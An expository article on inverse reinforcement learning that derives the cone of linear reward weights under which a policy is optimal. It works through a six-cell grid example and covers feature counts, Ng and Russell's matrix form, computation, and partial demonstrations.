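# Reward weights consistent with an optimal policy: computing the cone of half-spaces

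## Reward weights that make a policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward function, a rule that scores every situation, and a computer searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the computer is given the behavior, such as a driver's usual route or a path along which a person has steered a robot, and searches for reward functions that would make that behavior the best available. More than one reward function always fits. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, all the weights that fit form a cone with flat sides, which a computer can calculate from the behavior and a model of the environment.

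Copying the behavior directly is often simpler, but a reward carries over to new situations. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the reward function is often much more succinct than the best policy, especially in planning tasks. A rule like "stay off the grey cells" still makes sense on a new map, where a list of moves for the old map is useless.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually set the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an example small enough to check by hand, a grid of six cells:

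| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white, terminal) | 1 (grey) | 2 (white) |
| 3 (white) | 4 (white) | 5 (white) |

Each cell is a state, in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall keeps it in place. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Here every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor a move to the left might succeed eight times in ten. State 0 is terminal, so the agent collects that cell's reward once, on arrival, and the process ends.

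Each state s has a reward R(s). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. In this grid γ is 0.9, so the reward of a cell four moves away is multiplied by 0.6561. A policy π picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The example policy goes straight left from state 1 to the terminal cell. From state 2 it takes a longer route, down to 5, along the bottom row through 4 to 3, and up to 0.

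The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards the agent collects from state s onwards. Suppose a white cell gives a reward of −1 and the grey cell −4. From state 2, the policy passes through five white cells, counting state 2 and the terminal cell, so the value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = −4.0951. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Going left from state 2 leads through the grey cell and has an action value of −1 − 0.9·4 − 0.81 = −5.41. Going up or right hits the wall, which keeps the agent in state 2 for a turn, and has an action value of −4.6856.

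A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The grid has 1,024 deterministic policies (four actions in each of five non-terminal states), but a classical result makes it enough to check single deviations. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) also builds on this result, which says that a policy is optimal when its action in every state has the highest action value. In state 2 the policy meets this condition, since −4.0951 is the highest of the four action values.

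### One policy, many rewards

Doubling both rewards, to −2 and −8, doubles every value and action value, so their order stays the same and so does every choice. The same is true for any other positive factor. We therefore cannot infer the unit of an agent's reward from its behavior, just as we cannot tell from a shopper's choices whether the prices were in dollars or cents.

The policy can also remain optimal when the reward changes by more than a rescaling. If the grey cell's reward drops from −4 to −5 and the white cells stay at −1, the return of the shortcut from state 2 falls to −6.31, and the detour is still better at −4.0951. If the grey cell's reward is −2 instead, the shortcut's return is −3.61, so an optimal agent would take the shortcut. The observed behavior therefore rules out some rewards but is consistent with infinitely many others.

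Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this surplus of rewards degeneracy and treated it as the key difficulty of the field. They used a heuristic to pick one reward, the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. That is reasonable if the goal is to get a machine to act. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach further with an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. But to know what the evidence supports, one needs the whole set of rewards, because any single reward leaves out all the others that explain the behavior equally well.

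### Rewards as weighted sums

A set of functions can be awkward to write down. The usual way to make it manageable is to assume that the reward is linear in features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers that describe state s, and the reward weights w turn them into a reward. The observer knows φ but not w. The grid has two features, with φ(s) = (1, 0) for white cells and φ(s) = (0, 1) for the grey cell. In w = (w0, w1), w0 is therefore the reward of a white cell and w1 is the reward of the grey cell.

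The assumption only requires the reward to be linear in the weights; the features can be any function of the state. For example, a heating system might have the reward 40T − T², which peaks when the temperature T is 20 degrees. This reward is not linear in T, but it is linear in the features T and T², with weights 40 and −1. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that a program can also learn the features from raw observations, so a person need not design them. With one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the linear form covers every possible reward function on a finite set of states.

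For these reasons both papers call the assumption unrestrictive. This is fair as far as the formula goes, but the list of features still has to contain whatever the agent's reward depends on. Suppose the list for the grid leaves out color and holds a single feature, equal to 1 in every cell. The move from 3 up to 0 then requires a weight of zero or less, since a positive weight would make it better to linger. The detour from state 2 requires a weight of zero or more, since a negative weight would make the shorter route better. Only a weight of zero meets both requirements, and it doesn't explain the policy because it makes all policies equally good.

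In that case the result at least looks suspicious, but a missing feature can also go unnoticed. Suppose the grey cell is wet and the agent is avoiding water. An observer whose feature list includes "grey" but not "wet" gets weights that look ordinary. These weights predict the behavior on this grid but fail on the next one, where a grey cell is dry.

### Discounted feature counts

Linearity pays off as soon as one computes a value. Starting in state s and following π, the agent passes through states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. The weights do not change along the way, so they come out of the sum:

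V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ] = w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(s)

The vector μ(s) contains the discounted feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the agent's path from s. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) take the linear form and the term from Abbeel and Ng, and point out that each entry of μ(s) is itself the value the policy would have if that feature alone were the reward. The linear form also holds for action values. If μ(s, a) contains the counts when the agent first takes action a and then follows π, then Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a).

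In the grid, the long way from state 2 has discounted counts of (4.0951, 0) for white and grey cells. Going left first and then following the policy gives (1.81, 0.9), from a white cell now, a grey cell one step ahead and another white cell two steps ahead. With w = (−1, −4), these counts give the values −4.0951 and −5.41 from before.

The counts depend on the policy, the transitions, the discount factor and the features, but not on the reward weights, so one can compute them without knowing the agent's reward. The value of the policy under any candidate reward is then a single dot product of the counts and that reward's weights. Brown and Niekum stress that this saves computation, because their method evaluates a given policy once and does not have to solve a new planning problem for each reward it considers.

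### The behavioral equivalence class

The requirement that one action be at least as good as another is now a constraint on w alone, a·w ≥ 0, where a is a difference of feature counts. The weight vectors that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, which consists of a hyperplane (a line if there are two weights, a plane if there are three) and everything on one side of it. The vector a is the normal of the half-space. It is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the permitted side. The hyperplane passes through the origin because the inequality has no constant term.

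A polyhedral cone is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces of this kind. With two weights, it is typically a wedge with its tip at zero. If the cone contains w, it also contains every positive multiple of w, so changing the unit of reward doesn't affect whether the policy is optimal.

The behavioral equivalence class (BEC) of a policy is the set of weights under which the policy is optimal:

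BEC(π) = { w ∈ ℝ^k : π is optimal for the reward R(s) = w·φ(s) }

Brown and Niekum derive two inequalities for the grid, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. The first means that white cells cannot give a positive reward, or the agent would do better to wander than to finish. The second means that if white cells carry a penalty, the grey cell's penalty must be at least 2.539 times as large, or the shortcut from state 2 would be worth taking. The weights (−1, −4), (−2, −8) and (−1, −5) all belong to the class, but (−1, −2) does not.

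The word "equivalence" is slightly too strong. A weight vector belongs to the class of π if π is optimal under it, even if other policies are too. Two vectors in the class can therefore have different sets of optimal policies. Every policy is optimal under the zero vector, so the zero vector belongs to the class of every policy.

This set has other names. Brown, Schneider and colleagues call it the consistent reward set, others call it the feasible reward set, and Zhang and Parkes call it the "IRL space". Some of these papers also describe a polytope, although the set above is a cone. Zhang and Parkes do have a polytope, because they put an upper limit on the size of the rewards, which confines the cone to a box and makes it bounded.

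### How the set came into use

The McGill University slides trace this question to 1964, when Kalman posed the inverse problem for optimal control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to minimize a cost. He solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. In 1994 Boyd and colleagues characterized the solutions for general linear systems with quadratic costs. Ng and Russell extended the problem to MDPs in 2000. Before choosing a single reward, they described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and later work on the cone starts from that description.

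In 2008, Zhang and Parkes applied the set of rewards that make a policy optimal to an incentive problem. An interested party, such as a website that wants its users to write reviews, can attach payments to states but cannot dictate actions. The payments must be nonnegative, and their expected discounted total is capped. If the party knows the agent's reward, a linear program finds the cheapest payments that move this reward into the desired policy's set. If it doesn't, it guesses a reward consistent with the behavior so far, sets payments based on that guess, and observes the agent's response. Each wrong guess produces a new policy, which adds inequalities that the agent's true reward must satisfy. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and tested the method on a simulated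 advertising network.

Cakmak and Lopes used the half-spaces for teaching. A teacher who knows the right weights wants to show a learner as few examples as possible, so the teacher picks examples whose inequalities rule out many wrong weights. To measure how much is still unknown, Cakmak and Lopes drew weight vectors at random from a box around zero and computed the share that satisfied all the inequalities so far. For the grid policy, this share is about 4.9 percent over the square from −1 to 1 in both weights. The size of the square doesn't affect the share, because scaling a cone leaves it unchanged. In two of their four navigation tasks, a learner shown demonstrations from random starting points needed on average 16 times as many to do about as well as a learner shown the selected ones. In the other two tasks, it needed 8 times as many.

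Brown and Niekum gave the set its now common form, using feature counts as the normals of the half-spaces and a linear program to remove redundant inequalities. Their teaching algorithm selects demonstrations until the resulting inequalities define the whole cone of the teacher's policy, whereas the earlier method aimed to shrink a volume. On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the new algorithm chose 17.2 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then acted wrongly in 0.7 percent of states. The volume method, with ten million samples, stopped after 8.5 pairs and left the learner wrong in 18.6 percent of states. It also took almost three hours, compared with a second for the new algorithm. These tests used toy worlds with a known model and a teacher who makes no mistakes, so the results are evidence about the algorithm rather than its use on people. Brown and Niekum also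 use the selected demonstrations as a benchmark for active learning, where the learner chooses its own questions. Comparing how well a learner does after its own questions with how well it does after the same number of ideal examples shows how much its choice of questions could improve.

The most recent of these uses is testing. Brown, Schneider and colleagues describe a test, similar to a driver's test, for a robot that already has its own reward function. The robot passes if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. A tester who can read the robot's weights could compute the robot's policy and evaluate it, but would have to repeat this for every new robot. Instead, the tester can compute the inequalities once from the human's reward, then check any number of robots by plugging in their weights. Weights on the boundary of the cone of the human's policy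 can also make unwanted policies optimal, so the test uses a stricter version of the same inequalities.

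## From an optimal action to a linear inequality

Both inequalities for the grid, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, come from comparing the policy's moves with moves the agent could have made instead. Let a be the policy's action in state s, and let b be any other action there. If the policy is optimal, taking a is worth at least as much as taking b once and returning to the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b)

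Since Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a), and likewise for b, moving everything to one side gives

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The difference in brackets is the normal of the half-space. To compute it, split each count into the features of the present state and the discounted counts of the state the agent reaches next. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s′)

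where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The term φ(s) appears in both counts and cancels, because the agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes. Oh makes the same cancellation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, and then compares only where the two actions lead. In the grid, where every move succeeds, the normal is 0.9 times the difference between the counts of two neighboring cells. From state 2, the policy moves down to state 5, whose counts are (3.439, 0), while the shortcut leads left to state 1, whose counts are (0.9, 1). The difference is (2.539, −1), and dropping the positive factor 0.9 gives 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0.

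If a move can fail, the expected counts after it are the counts of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the move left from state 2 works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the expected counts are 0.8·(0.9, 1) + 0.2·(4.0951, 0). The difference becomes roughly (1.9, −0.8), or w1 ≤ 2.375·w0. The threshold drops because an unreliable shortcut is less attractive, so a smaller grey penalty is enough to explain the detour.

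### Why every inequality is necessary

Suppose the white weight is positive, say w = (1, −4). In state 3 the policy moves up to the terminal cell and collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the agent bumps into the bottom wall first, it collects 1 + 0.9·1.9 = 2.71, which is 0.81 more. After the bump it is back in state 3 with the same choice, so it can gain by bumping again, and if it bumps forever it collects 10.

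The general argument is the same. If the inequality for s and b fails, then Q(s, b) is larger than V(s). An agent that takes b on its first visit to s and then follows the original policy gains the difference. Taking b again on later visits cannot reduce its total and may add to it. So the policy that always takes b in s and otherwise copies the original has a higher value from s, which means the original was not optimal. Tel Aviv University's *Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides on optimal control, uses this argument to prove that a policy can be optimal only if its action has the highest action value in every state.

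The left side of the inequality also measures the difference in value between the two actions. With w = (−1, −2), the row for moving left in state 2 is 0.9·(−2.539 + 2) = −0.4851. This equals the detour's value, −4.0951, minus the shortcut's, −3.61, so the shortcut is better by 0.4851.

### Why single deviations are enough

The converse is less obvious. Each inequality compares the policy with a single departure from it, after which the agent follows the policy again. But an agent could depart from the policy in several states, and two moves that are bad separately might be good together. For instance, moving up from state 5 to state 2 seems pointless if the policy then brings the agent straight back down, but it might make sense if the agent then went left through the grey cell.

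After the last departure in such a plan, the agent follows the policy, so one of the inequalities covers that departure. Replacing it with the policy's own action therefore does not lower the plan's value and may raise it. The departure before it is then the last one, and the agent can replace it in the same way. With w = (−1, −4), going up from 5 and then left from 2 has a value of −5.869. Replacing the move left with the policy's move down raises this to about −4.686, and replacing the move up as well raises it to −3.439, the value of the policy.

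If a rival policy keeps departing from the original forever, it has no last departure to remove. But we can let the agent follow the rival for n steps and the original after that. Removing the departures one at a time, starting with the last, shows that this mixture is no better than the original for any n. As n grows, the mixture's value approaches the rival's, because rewards after step n are multiplied by at most γ^n. With γ = 0.9 and n = 100, that factor is less than 0.00003. The rival is therefore no better than the original. The argument also covers policies that choose at random or change over time, since each comparison changes only one step.

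Lecture notes from the Technion give a different argument for the same conclusion. The optimal values are the only solution of V(s) = max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over all actions. If every inequality holds, the policy's values solve this equation, so they are optimal.

Policy improvement, a standard method for finding an optimal policy, uses the same reasoning. Where an inequality fails, the agent switches to the better action, recomputes the values and checks again. Under w = (−1, −2), only the inequality in the shortcut's row fails, and after one switch in state 2 the new policy passes every check.

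The inequalities are necessary, so the cone includes all the weights that explain the policy, and sufficient, so it includes no others. Brown and Niekum's appendix proves only necessity, by starting with optimal actions and deriving the half-spaces. The argument about the last departure proves sufficiency. It also means that 15 inequalities are enough for the grid, instead of a comparison with each of the other 1,023 deterministic policies.

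### Ng and Russell's matrix form

The theorem goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Later papers usually state it with matrices. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(Tπ − Ta)(I − γTπ)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0

where the inequality applies to each entry of the resulting vector. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

Φ has one row per state and one column per feature, so Φw is the list of state rewards. For the grid, Φ is a 6×2 matrix with the row (0, 1) for the grey cell and (1, 0) for each of the others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and several other papers use a reward vector R here, with a separate unknown for each state. Using Φw instead reduces the grid's six unknowns to two.

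The matrix (I − γTπ)⁻¹ turns rewards into values. Tπ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γTπV, which rearranges to (I − γTπ)V = R. This system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. HTW Dresden's *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies* explains that the largest gap between any two solutions would be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

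Written out, the inverse is the sum I + γTπ + γ²Tπ² + …, and each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state from another. For the grid policy the entries are:

| Start | Visits to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6561 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 4.0951 | 0 |
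| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.439 | 0 |

Multiplying this table by Φ adds up the visits to white cells and to the grey cell separately, which gives the last two columns. These columns are the product (I − γTπ)⁻¹Φ, which contains the feature counts μ(s), with one row per state.

Ta is the transition table of an agent that takes action a everywhere. With the factor Tπ − Ta, row s of the product is the expected value of the next state under the policy, minus the expected value of the next state after action a. Multiplied by γ, this difference equals w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, a)), because φ(s) cancels. Multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a half-space, so the two forms agree. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* treats the entries of Ta(I − γTπ)⁻¹R as action values. Strictly, each entry is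 the action value minus the present reward, all divided by γ, but neither step affects the comparison.

Dividing by γ requires a nonzero γ, so *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the theorem for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. Brown and Niekum's definition of an MDP also allows 0. When γ = 0, the states an agent reaches next don't affect its return, so every policy is optimal under every reward. The feature-count form is correct in this case because all its normals are zero, but the matrix form would still impose w1 ≤ w0 because of the move in state 4.

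For the grid, the matrix form yields 24 rows, one for each combination of four actions and six states. Nine rows contain only zeros. Five of these compare the policy's action with itself, and the other four belong to the terminal state, where the agent has no choice to make. The remaining 15 rows are real comparisons. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the policy is the only optimal one exactly when the inequalities hold strictly. This condition must be limited to the 15 real comparisons, because the zero rows can never hold strictly.

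Some authors use a single name for the policy's action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) calls it a* and writes the first factor as Pa* − Pa. In the grid, a* would mean "down" in state 2, "up" in state 3 and "left" in states 1, 4 and 5, and the other actions need new names to match. Without this renaming, using the matrix for "left" as Pa* gives the inequalities for an agent that always goes left, even in state 3, where it would push against the wall forever.

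The 2025 paper then chooses one reward from the set. It caps the size of the rewards and looks for one that gives the policy's action a large total margin over the next-best action, summed across all states, with a penalty on large rewards. The inequalities are the constraints of this optimization. Because they are linear and the objective is convex, a standard solver can find a global optimum.

### Computing the inequalities

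Given the features, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy, the computation has three steps:

1. Solve (I − γTπ)M = Φ for the matrix M. Row s of M is μ(s).
2. For each non-terminal state s and each alternative b, compute the expected counts of the next state under the policy's action and under b, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Store each difference as one row of a matrix A. The cone is the set of all w with Aw ≥ 0.

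Working backwards from the terminal cell solves the linear system for the grid. State 0 has counts (1, 0). State 3 leads to state 0, so its white count is 1 + 0.9·1 = 1.9. State 4 leads to state 3, which gives 1 + 0.9·1.9 = 2.71, and repeating the step gives 3.439 for state 5 and 4.0951 for state 2. State 1 is grey and leads to state 0, so its counts are (0, 1) + 0.9·(1, 0) = (0.9, 1). Brown and Niekum note that reinforcement learning researchers often call these counts successor features, and that programs can estimate them without a model of the environment.

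The matrix A has one column per feature and at most |S|·(|A| − 1) rows, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. For the 81-cell grids in Brown and Niekum's experiments, which have four actions and eight features, A has at most 243 rows and eight columns, although each grid has about 6 × 10⁴⁸ deterministic policies.

Most of the computation goes into solving the linear system. Solving it directly takes on the order of |S|³ operations, plus |S|² for each feature. That is a negligible 600,000 or so operations for 81 states and eight features, but it is impractical for a million states. Because most states lead to only a few others, a program can instead start with a guess for the counts and repeatedly replace each μ(s) by φ(s) plus γ times the expected counts of the next state. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so more patient agents require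 more passes. Reducing the error a millionfold takes 132 passes at γ = 0.9 and 1,375 at γ = 0.99.

When states are continuous, we cannot list every inequality. Brown and Niekum suggest sampling paths of the policy and using the states on those paths. If the counts are exact, every sampled inequality is valid but some may be missing, so the resulting set of weights can be too large but not too small.

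The inequalities can also save computation in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns each reward a probability instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Programs that do this try thousands of reward vectors and normally have to find an optimal policy for each. Brown and Niekum point out that if a new vector satisfies the inequalities of a policy the program has already found, that policy is also optimal for the new vector, so the program can reuse it.

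### The fifteen inequalities of the grid

The table lists every comparison in the grid. Each normal is the difference in counts between the next cell under the policy and the next cell under the alternative, without the common factor of 0.9.

| State | Policy's move | Alternative | Normal | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left to 0 | up, stays in 1 | (0.1, −1) | w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 |
| 1 | left to 0 | right to 2 | (−3.0951, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
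| 1 | left to 0 | down to 4 | (−1.71, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 2 | down to 5 | up, stays in 2 | (−0.6561, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 2 | down to 5 | right, stays in 2 | (−0.6561, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 2 | down to 5 | left to 1 | (2.539, −1) | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 |
| 3 | up to 0 | down, stays in 3 | (−0.9, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 3 | up to 0 | left, stays in 3 | (−0.9, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 3 | up to 0 | right to 4 | (−1.71, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 4 | left to 3 | up to 1 | (1, −1) | w1 ≤ w0 |
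| 4 | left to 3 | down, stays in 4 | (−0.81, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 4 | left to 3 | right to 5 | (−1.539, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 5 | left to 4 | up to 2 | (−1.3851, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 5 | left to 4 | right, stays in 5 | (−0.729, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |
| 5 | left to 4 | down, stays in 5 | (−0.729, 0) | w0 ≤ 0 |

Twelve of the normals point in the direction (−1, 0), so they all describe the same half-space, w0 ≤ 0. Seven of these come from bumping into a wall in a white cell. A bump only adds a turn, during which the agent collects the white reward again. If that reward were positive, the extra turn would be a gain, and going straight to the exit would not be optimal. The other five come from walking away from the exit, which also adds white cells to the path.

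Their lengths differ because an extra turn lengthens the path at its far end, where discounting is heaviest. A bump in state 3, one move from the exit, gives 0.9, while a bump in state 2, four moves away under the policy, gives 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The length doesn't change the half-space, but it affects methods that choose a reward by its margin, such as the convex program above, because a longer normal means a larger loss from the same wrong weights.

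The three remaining inequalities involve the grey cell. Bumping into the wall in state 1 adds a turn on grey and delays the terminal cell's penalty by a turn, which reduces that penalty by a tenth at this discount factor. The grey penalty must be at least as large as this reduction, so w1 ≤ 0.1·w0.

From state 4, the policy reaches the exit through state 3, but it could get there just as fast through state 1. The two routes differ only in the color of the middle cell. The policy takes the route with the white cell, so w1 ≤ w0.

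The comparison in state 2 is between the detour 2→5→4→3→0 and the shortcut 2→1→0. One step ahead, the agent is on white on the detour and on grey on the shortcut. Two steps ahead it is on white either way. The detour then adds two more white cells, three and four steps ahead. Dividing by the common factor γ leaves

(1 + γ² + γ³)·w0 ≥ w1

and with γ = 0.9 the bracket is 2.539. Brown and Niekum's appendix contains the same calculation, but refers to the top right cell as state 3, although its feature list numbers the states from 0.

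When w0 is zero or negative, the bound 2.539·w0 is at least as strict as w0 and 0.1·w0, so the 15 inequalities reduce to the two that Brown and Niekum report. In larger problems, a linear program identifies the redundant inequalities. Candidate weights are quick to check by hand. For example, (1, −4) fails the twelve inequalities that require w0 ≤ 0 and satisfies the other three.

### Conventions that change the cone

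Most errors in these calculations come from the set-up rather than the algebra, and the result often looks plausible. The terminal state is the usual source. In the grid the agent collects its reward once and the process ends, so its row in every transition matrix consists of zeros. Some software expects the probabilities in each row to add up to 1 and makes the terminal state lead back to itself. The agent then collects the white reward forever, and the white count of state 0 rises from 1 to 10. Other programs pay nothing in the terminal state. The resulting cones differ:

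| Terminal cell pays | White count of state 0 | Cone |
|---|---|---|
| once | 1 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 |
| nothing | 0 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.71·w0 |
| every turn, forever | 10 | w1 ≤ w0 |

If the terminal cell gives its reward forever, every path that stays on white cells has a white count of 10, however long it takes to reach the exit. The policy's quick exit then gives no information about the weights, so the limit on w0 disappears. To avoid this while keeping rows that add up to 1, one can add a seventh state whose features are all zero and let the terminal cell lead there.

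The discount factor also affects which weights pass. At γ = 0.5, the threshold 1 + γ² + γ³ is 1.375, so the weights (−1, −2) would pass. An observer who assumes too low a discount factor therefore accepts grey penalties too small to explain the detour. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states its optimality conditions in terms of both an estimated discount factor and an estimated reward.

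Rewards may also depend on the action. If the reward depends only on the cell, collecting it in the present cell or on arrival in the next makes no difference apart from the factor γ. But if actions have features, φ(s, a) and φ(s, b) can differ and no longer cancel. Suppose a third feature, with weight wb, equals 1 whenever the agent bumps into a wall. The policy never bumps, so this feature's count is zero in every state, and comparing only the next states would leave wb unconstrained. The correct row for a downward bump in state 3 is −0.81·w0 − wb ≥ 0, so if w0 = −1, the bonus wb can be at most 0.81.

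When every state-action pair has its own free reward, one can directly construct all the rewards that make a policy optimal. *On the Effective Horizon* states the conditions as Q(s, a) = V(s) for actions the policy uses and Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for the others. One can therefore choose any value V(s) for each state and any nonnegative shortfall for each unused action. The reward is then V(s), minus the shortfall, minus γ times the expected value of the next state. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and states 2, 5 and 1 have values −4, −3 and −2. If the policy moves down from 2 to 5, that action must have reward −4 + 2.7 = −1.3. Moving left from 2 to 1 with a shortfall of 1 must have reward −4 − 1 + 1.8 = −3.2. If rewards depend only on the state, the values and shortfalls can't be chosen freely, because all actions in a state must have the same reward.

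A harder error to spot is computing the counts under a policy other than the observed one, such as a policy the program has computed from its current guess at the reward. If that policy differs from the observed one only in state 4, where it moves up through the grey cell, the counts of state 4 become (1.81, 0.9) and those of state 5 become (2.629, 0.81). Comparing "down" with "left" in state 2 then gives w1 ≤ 9.1·w0, and comparing "left" with a bump in state 5 gives w1 ≥ 9.1·w0. Together with w0 ≤ 0, these leave a single ray, on which the grey penalty is exactly 9.1 times the white one. The ray lies inside the true cone, so every weight vector on it explains the observed policy, and testing those weights would not reveal the mistake. To reveal it, one can choose weights such as (−1, −4), find an optimal policy for them by ordinary planning, and check whether they satisfy the inequalities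 the program produces for that policy.

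## What a partial demonstration says about the weights

The fifteen inequalities of the grid use the policy's action in every non-terminal cell. An observer often sees less than that, for example one trip from one starting cell. The weights that satisfy the inequalities of the demonstrated state-action pairs form the demonstration cone. If D is the set of pairs (s, a) that the observer saw, the cone is

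BEC(D | π) = { w : w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every (s, a) in D and every action b }

The demonstration cone is defined by only some of the policy's inequalities, so it always contains the policy's cone. Further demonstrations either shrink it or leave it unchanged, and once D covers every state, the two cones are the same.

Suppose the agent starts in state 5 and goes 5→4→3→0. Nine of the fifteen inequalities come from the states on this path. Eight of them are w0 ≤ 0, and the ninth, from the option of going up in state 4, is w1 ≤ w0. The weights (−1, −1) satisfy all nine, although an agent with these weights would take the shortcut from state 2. The agent never visits a state where avoiding the grey cell takes extra moves, so equal penalties remain possible. A path from state 2 adds w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 and recovers the whole cone.

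Brown and Niekum report the same two cones. In their appendix, they write the smaller demonstration's inequalities as −w1 ≥ 0 and w1 − w2 ≥ 0, because they number the weights from 1 here and from 0 everywhere else. Reading w1 as the grey weight in these inequalities gives the wrong cone.

The table gives the cone for each starting cell, with the share of weight vectors between −1 and 1 that pass:

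| Start | Moves shown | Demonstration cone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | w0 ≤ 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0.1·w0 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 2 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4 | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 4.9% |

A longer path does not always rule out more reward weights. Starting in state 5 instead of state 4 shows one more move but excludes no additional weights, since that move only confirms that leaving is optimal.

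If a teacher picked the starting cell, that choice can be evidence too. Brown and Niekum built a Bayesian learner that favors rewards under which the demonstration is both optimal and well chosen. For each candidate reward, it compares how informative the demonstration is with the best set of equally many demonstrations, and lowers the reward's probability if the two differ. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than one that used only optimality. The half-spaces don't depend on why the path was shown, but this further inference fails if the path was just convenient to record.

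### What the agent does next

The first move from state 2 alone seems to be enough, since its inequalities give the whole cone. But those inequalities depend on the assumption that the agent then walks along the bottom row and leaves.

Suppose the observer saw only the move from 2 to 5. Under the weights (1, −4), the best plan is to stay on white cells forever, and moving down from state 2 is one optimal first move. These weights are therefore consistent with the observed move, but they violate the inequality w0 ≤ 0. The weights that make "down" optimal in state 2 fill about 42 percent of the square, compared with 4.9 percent for the demonstration cone.

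The counts μ(s, a) and μ(s, b) both include the teacher's later actions, and a learner who saw only part of the policy does not know these. A smaller example shows that the resulting cone can be too large as well as too small. From cell A, action a leads to an exit with reward x, and action b leads to cell B. From B, action c leads to an exit with reward y, and d leads to an exit with reward z. Nothing else gives a reward, so the weights are (x, y, z). The teacher would choose c in B, but the learner sees only what happens in A. With γ = 0.9 and all three weights between −1 and 1, the sets are:

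| Seen in A | Demonstration cone | Weights that make the action optimal |
|---|---|---|
| a | x ≥ γy (50%) | x ≥ γy and x ≥ γz (35%) |
| b | γy ≥ x (50%) | γy ≥ x or γz ≥ x (65%) |

The cone computed after observing a contains (1, 1, 100). Under these weights, a is a serious mistake, because going to B and taking d is worth 90 times as much. The inequality doesn't exclude these weights because it is derived by assuming that anyone who reaches B takes c.

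Once the learner has seen b, the cone excludes (1, 0, 2), although b followed by d beats a under these weights by 1.8 to 1. The learner can conclude only that γ·max(y, z) ≥ x. The weights that satisfy this inequality do not form an intersection of half-spaces, because such an intersection is convex and so contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Both (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) satisfy the inequality, but their midpoint, (1, 1, 1), does not, since γ·max(y, z) is 0.9 there and x is 1.

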